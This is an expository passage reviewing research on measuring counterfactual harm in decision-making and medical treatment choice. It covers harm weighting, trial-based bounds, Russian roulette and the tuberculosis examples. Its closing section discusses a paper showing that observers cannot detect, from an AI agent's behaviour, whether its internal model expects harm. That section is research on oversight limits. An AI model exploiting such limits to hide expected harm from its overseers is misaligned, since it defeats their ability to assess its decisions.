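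To deal with unfair distributions of harm, Beckers and colleagues let the modeller list groups that a policy should not harm disproportionately. If the average harm in a listed group exceeds the average in the whole population by more than β, they add a penalty α to the total. With β = 0.1, the policy that targets the minority does an average harm of 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 to that group, compared with 0.01 in the population, so its total becomes 1,000 + α. With random selection, everyone's expected harm is 0.01, so there is no penalty. If the list includes single individuals, the penalty also applies to the policy with one certain victim, but not to the lottery.

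The penalty is crude because it is the same whether a group's harm is just over the threshold or far above it, and whether one group suffers or several do. If every available policy disproportionately harms some listed group, we must again choose by comparing sums, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge.

### Weighting the probabilities

Another approach changes the probabilities before adding. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, start from evidence that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. They replace each person's probability p of suffering a unit of harm with a weighted probability w(p), and call the sum the perceived harm. One standard weighting function, due to the economist Drazen Prelec, is

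w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

where α is between 0 and 1 and controls how strongly people distort probabilities (it is unrelated to the penalty above). With α = 0.5, the ways of allocating one unit of harm among 100 people compare as follows.

| Who is at risk | Expected harm | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with certainty | 1 | 1 |
| Two people, 50% each | 1 | 2 × 0.435 = 0.87 |
| Three people, one third each | 1 | 3 × 0.351 = 1.05 |
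| All 100 people, 1% each | 1 | 100 × 0.117 = 11.7 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that splitting the risk between two people gives the lowest perceived harm for every α below 1. They think this may help explain some real policies, such as a change to the American draft. Men were once liable to be drafted at any time from 18 to 26. A later system drafted 20-year-olds first and lowered the risk in each following year, which concentrated the uncertainty on fewer people. The pattern reverses for benefits, and a lottery open to everyone looks best when there is little to hand out. Heidari and colleagues are describing how people react, not recommending these allocations.

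Beckers and colleagues present weighting as a way around the problem of the single victim. But with these weights, the lottery looks almost twelve times as harmful as certain harm to one person, which is the opposite of the intuition they want to explain. The penalty for disproportionate harm explains that intuition better.

They also doubt that a single weighting function would fit all cases, because people sometimes ignore small probabilities instead of exaggerating them. In their example, a maker of self-driving cars must choose whether its cars drive at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. A quick trip has utility 1, a slower one 0.9 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, but most people in the example want the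 faster car even after hearing the figures. If the weighting function w turns a probability of one in two million into 0, the harm of driving at the limit drops to 0, which makes the faster car the less harmful choice.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the risk of another attack, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people tend to underweight rare dangers they know from experience and overweight those they know from descriptions, though a recent bad experience can reverse this.

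Beckers and colleagues apply the same idea to a puzzle from Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. The headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one in a million risk of death, since people accept such a risk when they drive to the chemist for painkillers. But that risk seems worse than one death if it comes from a poisonous gas drifting over a city. Beckers and colleagues reply that these judgments do not form a cycle, because people ignore the risk of driving and exaggerate the risk from the gas.

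This is a plausible account of people's reactions, but the expected number of deaths is about five in either case. A policy-maker who adopted the public's weights would give the road deaths no weight. Beckers and colleagues suspect that people may accept such risks partly because they value being able to drive when they like, which would be a reason to treat the two cases differently. They leave it to policy-makers to balance how people weigh risks against how they should.

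Weighting also cannot explain why one death seems worse than *any* number of headaches, because the headaches are certain. Beckers and colleagues instead treat the person who dies as a group that suffers disproportionately, and add a penalty for that. But enough headaches will exceed the penalty, whatever its size.

There is also a technical problem with weighting the probability of each context, as Beckers and colleagues do, rather than each person's overall probability of harm, as Heidari and colleagues do. With α = 0.5, a 1% chance of a unit of harm counts as 0.117 if it is a single context. Splitting that context in two by whether it is raining, with a probability of 0.5% each, raises the harm to 2 × 0.100 = 0.2. The rain does not affect anyone's injuries, so the amount of harm should not depend on whether the model includes it.

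### A limit on total harm

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, look for the change of policy that most improves the average outcome while keeping expected harm below a fixed limit, so they don't have to decide how much benefit would offset a given harm. Harm here means doing worse than under one's current treatment. They use the largest figure for harm consistent with the data, because trials rarely show how many people a change would harm.

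Under certain conditions, the best policy ranks groups by the average gain from switching treatment divided by this worst-case harm, and switches them in that order until it reaches the limit. In a numerical example, a new treatment would raise the share of good outcomes in one group from 15% to 65%. The gain is 0.5, but the 15% who do well now might all do badly after the switch, so the ratio is 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3. In another group, the share would rise from 55% to 95%. The gain is 0.4, but at most 5% can lose out because only 5% do badly on the new treatment, so the ratio is 0.4/0.05, or 8, and this group switches first.

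The limit applies to the population as a whole, so most of the permitted harm could still fall on one group, as Scauda and colleagues acknowledge. They could add a separate limit for each group, but then a single ranking would generally not be enough to find the best policy.

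## Whether counterfactual harm can be measured and should guide decisions

Scauda and colleagues use a worst-case figure for harm because even a perfect randomised trial rarely shows how many people a treatment harms. Such a trial assigns patients to treatment or no treatment by chance, so the two groups are alike on average. From the results, we can work out what share of patients would survive if everyone had the treatment and what share would if nobody did. But under the definition Richens and colleagues use, the treatment harms a patient who would survive without it and die with it. To count these patients, we would need the joint counterfactual distribution, which gives the probabilities of what would happen to the same person under both options, but each patient in the trial gets only one option.

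### What a trial can reveal

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out exactly how much the results can tell us. Let p₀ be the share of patients who survive without treatment, p₁ the share who survive with it, and h the unknown share whom it harms. There are four kinds of patient:

| Patients who | Share |
|---|---|
| Survive with or without treatment | p₀ − h |
| Survive only without it (harm) | h |
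| Survive only with it (benefit) | p₁ − p₀ + h |
| Die with or without it | 1 − p₁ − h |

The trial gives us p₀ and p₁ but not h. However, none of the four shares can be negative, so

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

Every value of h in this range fits the results equally well, so more patients would not narrow it.

The survival rate is 0.5 without treatment (p₀) and 0.8 with either of the two treatments (p₁), so the share of patients harmed lies between 0 and 0.2 for both. In the causal model that Richens and colleagues use, this share is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, but trials that record only survival cannot reveal the difference.

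The lower limit on the share of patients harmed is above zero only when the treatment makes survival less likely. If survival fell from 80% to 50%, we would know that the treatment harmed at least 30% of patients. If the average stays the same, we know very little about how many people were harmed. Kallus gives the example of a website where half of the users click on something in both the old version and the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

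### Narrowing the range

We can learn more if we know something about the patients before treatment. Suppose a test shows which patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated. A treatment harms any robust patient who dies after receiving it, and it cannot harm the others, who would have died without it. Treatment 1 kills no robust patients, so its harm is exactly 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of robust patients, who are half of all patients, so its harm is exactly 0.1.

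A test for resistance to treatment 1 would be much less useful. Half of the resistant patients survive with treatment and half survive without it, but the results do not show whether these are the same people. Since 40% of patients are resistant, the range for treatment 1 is still 0 to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Kallus proves that we can find the exact share harmed by switching everyone to a treatment only if, in almost every group we can distinguish, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options. Few medical tests can separate patients this well, though weaker tests can still narrow the range.

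*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) combines trials with records of what happens when people choose their own treatment, which can help show how many people a treatment harms. Suppose half of the patients survive in each arm of a trial, so the treatment might harm anywhere from none to half of them. Outside the trial, patients from the same population decide for themselves whether to take it, and all of them survive. If the treatment had no effect, half of them would have died whatever they chose. Both sets of data fit only if the treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half, and people somehow choose correctly.

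Researchers also narrow the range by assuming that healthier patients do better whatever treatment they get, which is often plausible. In its strongest form, this assumption puts the harm at the bottom of the range, which is right for treatment 1 but wrong for treatment 2. No experiment can test the assumption directly, because it concerns how the same person would fare under both options. Richens and colleagues made a similar assumption about random noise in their aripiprazole model.

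### The dispute in medicine

Some statisticians think that doctors should give extra weight to harm despite these difficulties. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, allow the loss from harming a patient to be larger than the gain from benefiting one. If it is w times as large, a doctor should treat when

P(benefit) ≥ w × P(harm)

This is essentially the rule that Beckers and colleagues attribute to Mueller and Pearl, with w equal to 1 plus the harm aversion λ.

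Benefit minus harm equals the gain in survival, so a doctor who weights the two equally (w = 1) treats whenever treatment improves survival, and needs only a trial to apply this rule. The dispute is about whether harm should get more weight than benefit (w > 1).

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) think counterfactual harm should not guide decisions. They defend ordinary decision theory, which considers only each option's possible outcomes and how likely they are. They call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do real harm if doctors use it.

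The two treatments show how that could happen. Suppose that a doctor with w = 3 knows only the trial results and prepares for the worst case, in which either treatment harms 20% of patients and benefits 50%. Since 0.5 is less than 3 × 0.2, the doctor gives neither treatment, and survival falls from 80% to 50%, even though treatment 1 harms nobody. A doctor with the same w who knew the true figures would accept either treatment, so the loss comes from not knowing the joint distribution. But even with full knowledge, a doctor who follows any rule other than maximizing average survival accepts some additional deaths to avoid deaths that the treatment itself causes.

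Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, distinguish this counterfactual notion of harm from an *interventionist* one, in which a treatment is harmful if patients' average utility is lower with it than with the standard treatment. We can measure interventionist harm in a trial without knowing how any individual would have fared otherwise. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they reply to Mueller and Pearl that in uncontroversial settings the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm and so lead to the same decisions.

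Treatments 1 and 2 are equally good by the interventionist standard, so it gives no reason for the preference for treatment 1 that Richens and colleagues attribute to doctors. A doctor who wanted to respect that preference without losing any extra lives could use counterfactual harm only to break ties. This would favour treatment 1 if the doctor knew how the treatments worked.

### Russian roulette

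Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, give a case where giving harm extra weight leads to absurd advice. You must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, each holding one bullet. The usual gun has six chambers and the new one has seven, so switching to the new gun raises your chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7. The outcomes of the two guns are independent.

| Result with | Six chambers | Seven chambers | Probability |
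|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gun matters | Live | Live | 30/42 |
| Neither gun matters | Die | Die | 1/42 |
| Switching saves you | Die | Live | 6/42 |
| Switching kills you | Live | Die | 5/42 |

If being saved counts for 0.5 and being killed counts for −1, the value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so following the rule means choosing the more dangerous gun. The formula from Richens and colleagues leads to the same choice for any λ above 0.2, if the six-chamber gun is the default and the results are independent.

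Gelman and Mikhaeil attribute the problem to treating the result of each spin as a fixed fact about the player. They propose calculating the chance of survival with each gun first and applying the extra weight afterwards. The value of switching is then 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which is positive. The answer changes because they average over the spins before comparing the guns. Accepting that the spins are random would not be enough to change it, since the joint probabilities in the table stay the same, and Beckers also treats the two results as independent in his nondeterministic models.

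Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a snakebite. The current antidote fails for people with one genetic condition, who make up a sixth of the population, and a new antidote fails for people with another, independent condition, who make up a seventh. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching would kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. They think giving extra weight to harm can make sense here.

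It is not clear that the patient should agree. If nobody can test for either condition, a snakebite patient has the same reason to want the new antidote as a player has to want the seven-chamber gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept something similar in a business example, where a company will lose either the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6 or those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Who would leave is already settled, but they say it could make sense to treat this as random because nothing relevant distinguishes the two groups. The case for keeping the old antidote must then rest on something other than the patient's chances, such as a doctor's special responsibility for deaths that a change of treatment causes.

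### Is the extra weight incoherent?

Gelman and Mikhaeil also object that such utilities violate the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, conditions that consistent preferences between gambles should meet. One is transitivity, which means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Someone who breaks the axioms may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

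Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that this depends on how we describe the gambles. If we list only what actually happens to the player, a preference that also depends on what would have happened can break the axioms. They prove that maximizing expected counterfactual utility satisfies all the axioms if we instead list what would happen under every option.

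They also defend the numbers by applying them to a judge's choice between releasing a defendant and requiring cash bail. Without bail, 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest before trial, and with bail 6/7 would. If a defendant's outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14% of defendants and causes the rearrest of about 12%. A judge who cares more about the harms of state coercion than about its benefits might reasonably choose release.

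This is a sensible preference, but the example does not clearly support a penalty for counterfactual harm. Jail is bad for defendants whether or not it affects their chance of rearrest, and a judge can count that against bail in an ordinary utility function. Koch and colleagues themselves point out that an ordinary utility function would recommend the six-chamber gun if it gave enough weight against switching. The 12% figure also assumes independence, since the two rearrest rates alone allow any figure from 0 to about 14%.

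The proof shows that someone who puts extra weight on harm can be consistent, but it doesn't show that the weight is right, since a consistent person could still choose the more dangerous gun.

Koch and colleagues also criticize Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair. There is more than one way to average before comparing. Under mild conditions, the resulting rule makes the same recommendations as some ordinary utility function, so harm no longer gets special treatment. In the roulette example, for instance, halving the gain from a safer gun never changes which gun is safer.

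Their analysis connects the choice of utility function to what we can measure. A counterfactual utility is *additive* if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of only one option. Koch and Imai had shown that additive utilities are the largest class whose expected values we can always calculate from each option's results alone. Benefit minus harm is additive because it equals the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it. Adding a penalty for harm makes the utility non-additive, because the penalty applies only when a patient would survive without treatment and die with it. A trial therefore cannot supply the part of the calculation that gives harm the extra weight Dawid and Senn reject.

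### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, argue that comparing treatments by counterfactual harm can produce a circular ranking. They invent an example of patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, and rank six possible outcomes from worst (1) to best (6).

| Option | Worse result | Better result |
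|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics harm only patients who develop extensively drug-resistant disease but whose infection would have stayed latent without treatment. Half of all patients develop that disease, and at most 1/6 of all patients would have died without treatment. The share harmed is therefore between 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 and 1/2, and everyone else benefits. The same kind of reasoning gives the other ranges.

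| Switch | Share who do better | Share who do worse |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

Suppose we switch treatments whenever at least as many patients would benefit as would be harmed. We then move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, from strong to weak, and from weak back to no treatment.

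Better knowledge of the joint distribution would not necessarily help. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better under every option:

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(Their appendix gives the third group a 6 under weak antibiotics, but only a 3 fits the trial results.) Each switch now benefits 2/3 of patients and harms 1/3. The circle remains even with some extra weight on harm. It disappears only when w is above 2, because the rule then rejects every switch.

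### What breaks the circle

The rule counts how many patients do better or worse, but ignores by how much. Dying instead of developing resistant tuberculosis counts the same as having side effects instead of none. If we use the ranks from 1 to 6 as utilities, all three options average 3.5, so none is harmful in the interventionist sense. The rule also changes its baseline at every step, comparing strong antibiotics with no treatment and then weak antibiotics with strong ones.

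Correcting either feature is enough to stop the circle:

- If we keep the moving baseline but weigh each gain and loss by its utility, the benefit of a switch minus its harm equals the change in average utility. A rule that requires benefits to exceed harms then allows only switches that raise average utility, so a series of them can never return to where it started.
- If we keep counting patients but compare every option with no treatment, strong antibiotics come out ahead by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and weak antibiotics come out behind by the same amount. Strong antibiotics rank first, no treatment second and weak antibiotics last.

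The formula from Richens and colleagues gives each option a single score, equal to its expected utility minus λ times its expected harm relative to one fixed default. Because the scores are numbers, if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The circle is therefore an objection to pairwise comparisons by headcount, not to every use of counterfactual harm.

We can work out the scores for the population above with no treatment as the default. Sawant and Stensrud also suggest a more realistic set of utilities, in which the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10.

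| Option | Average utility, ranks 1 to 6 | Average utility, second scale | Expected harm on either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 3.5 | 4.17 | 0 |
| Strong antibiotics | 3.5 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3.5 | 5 | 0.67 |

On the second scale, strong antibiotics score highest until λ reaches 2.75, and giving no treatment scores highest above that. With the ranks as utilities, giving no treatment scores highest for any positive λ. But if we make either strong or weak antibiotics the default, that treatment scores highest instead. A fixed default guarantees a consistent ranking, but when the averages are equal, the choice of default determines which option comes first.

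An interventionist ranking needs no default, but it depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud show that changing the utilities can put the three options in any order, even if death stays the worst outcome and a complete cure the best. For example, utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 rank leaving patients untreated first and giving them strong antibiotics last. Measuring average survival avoids much of this difficulty, but only by ignoring every difference between patients who live.

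Koch and colleagues reach a similar but more general conclusion about consistency. Preferences can violate transitivity if they depend on which options are available, as in Sawant and Stensrud's pairwise comparisons, but not if they depend on a fixed context.

### Where *Quantifying Harm* stands

In the expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues see the medical dispute as a simpler form of their disagreement with Richens and colleagues. Mueller and Pearl in effect treat no treatment as the default action, and Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case where λ is 0. Sarvet and Stensrud extend Dawid and Senn's rule to more treatments and outcomes, and the formula from Richens and colleagues does the same for Mueller and Pearl's rule.

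Beckers and colleagues therefore object to both sides. Mueller and Pearl's rule, like the basic formula from Richens and colleagues, leaves out preempted deaths. Dawid and Senn's rule has the limits of maximizing expected utility, which in the restaurant example required Alice to give the waiter all her cash. Beckers and colleagues add that the debate is about individual patients, while health policy usually affects groups and so also raises questions about how harm is distributed.

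Their own measure is closer to Dawid and Senn's approach than this suggests. In cases without preemption, we can find the harm to a patient by capping all utilities at the default, then subtracting the patient's utility from the highest they could have got under any option. That highest utility is the same whichever option we are judging, so the option with the least expected harm is the one with the highest expected capped utility.

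This is why the two treatments, which have the same survival rate, tie once we leave out preempted deaths. We cannot learn from a trial what share of patients would survive under at least one of the options, but we don't need that share to rank them. We need to know more about how the treatments work only if we want to count preempted deaths.

### An AI agent's estimate of harm

The same limits apply to an observer who wants to know how much harm an AI agent expects to do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt assume that an agent acts on an internal causal model that we cannot inspect. They call the agent *grounded* if its model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment we observe. We can then learn a grounded agent's predictions by watching what happens after each decision.

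Suppose an outcome is either good (1) or bad (0), and compare a decision d with a baseline decision d₀. The agent's expected harm is the probability, according to its own model, that d₀ would lead to a good outcome and d to a bad one. Let p₀ and p₁ now be the chances of a good outcome under d₀ and d. A grounded agent's model must get both chances right, but it can use any joint probabilities consistent with them, as with the four kinds of patient. The agent's expected harm therefore lies between max{0, p₀ − p₁} and min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

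The formula printed in the paper has different limits, max{0, p₀ + p₁ − 1} and min{p₀, p₁}, which bound the probability that *both* decisions would lead to a good outcome. For treatment 2 they give a range of 0.3 to 0.5, which excludes the true harm of 0.1. The range given here, 0 to 0.2, follows from the paper's definition of harm.

An agent that prescribes treatment 2 would therefore make the same prescriptions whether its model implies that it harms nobody or that it harms a fifth of its patients. Its behaviour still limits the possible harm rates to a range that is never wider than 0.5, and that is narrow whenever either decision nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

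Bellot and colleagues find that fairness is harder to judge from outside. They ask whether, according to the agent's model, a person would have fared differently as a member of another group, such as another gender. The differences consistent with the agent's observed behaviour always span a range of width 1 that includes zero, which would mean no difference. Observing the agent can therefore never show that its model treats a decision as unfair, or even as close to fair.

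Detecting harm has a similar limit. The lower end of the range is above zero only if the agent's decision does worse on average than the baseline. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent chooses whatever gives the best average result according to its model, and a grounded agent's model is right about those averages. The lower end is therefore zero for any decision such an agent chooses. We can never show from its behaviour in that environment that it expects to do any harm, though we may be able to show that it expects to do little.

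These results assume that we can observe the outcomes that matter to the agent and that its predictions are accurate. Bellot and colleagues show that we can relax both assumptions, though this generally widens the bounds. They conclude that safety also requires designing or inferring agents' internal models. To assess harm, an agent's model would have to represent how the same person would fare under different decisions. The agent could get this wrong even if it predicted every observed result correctly.
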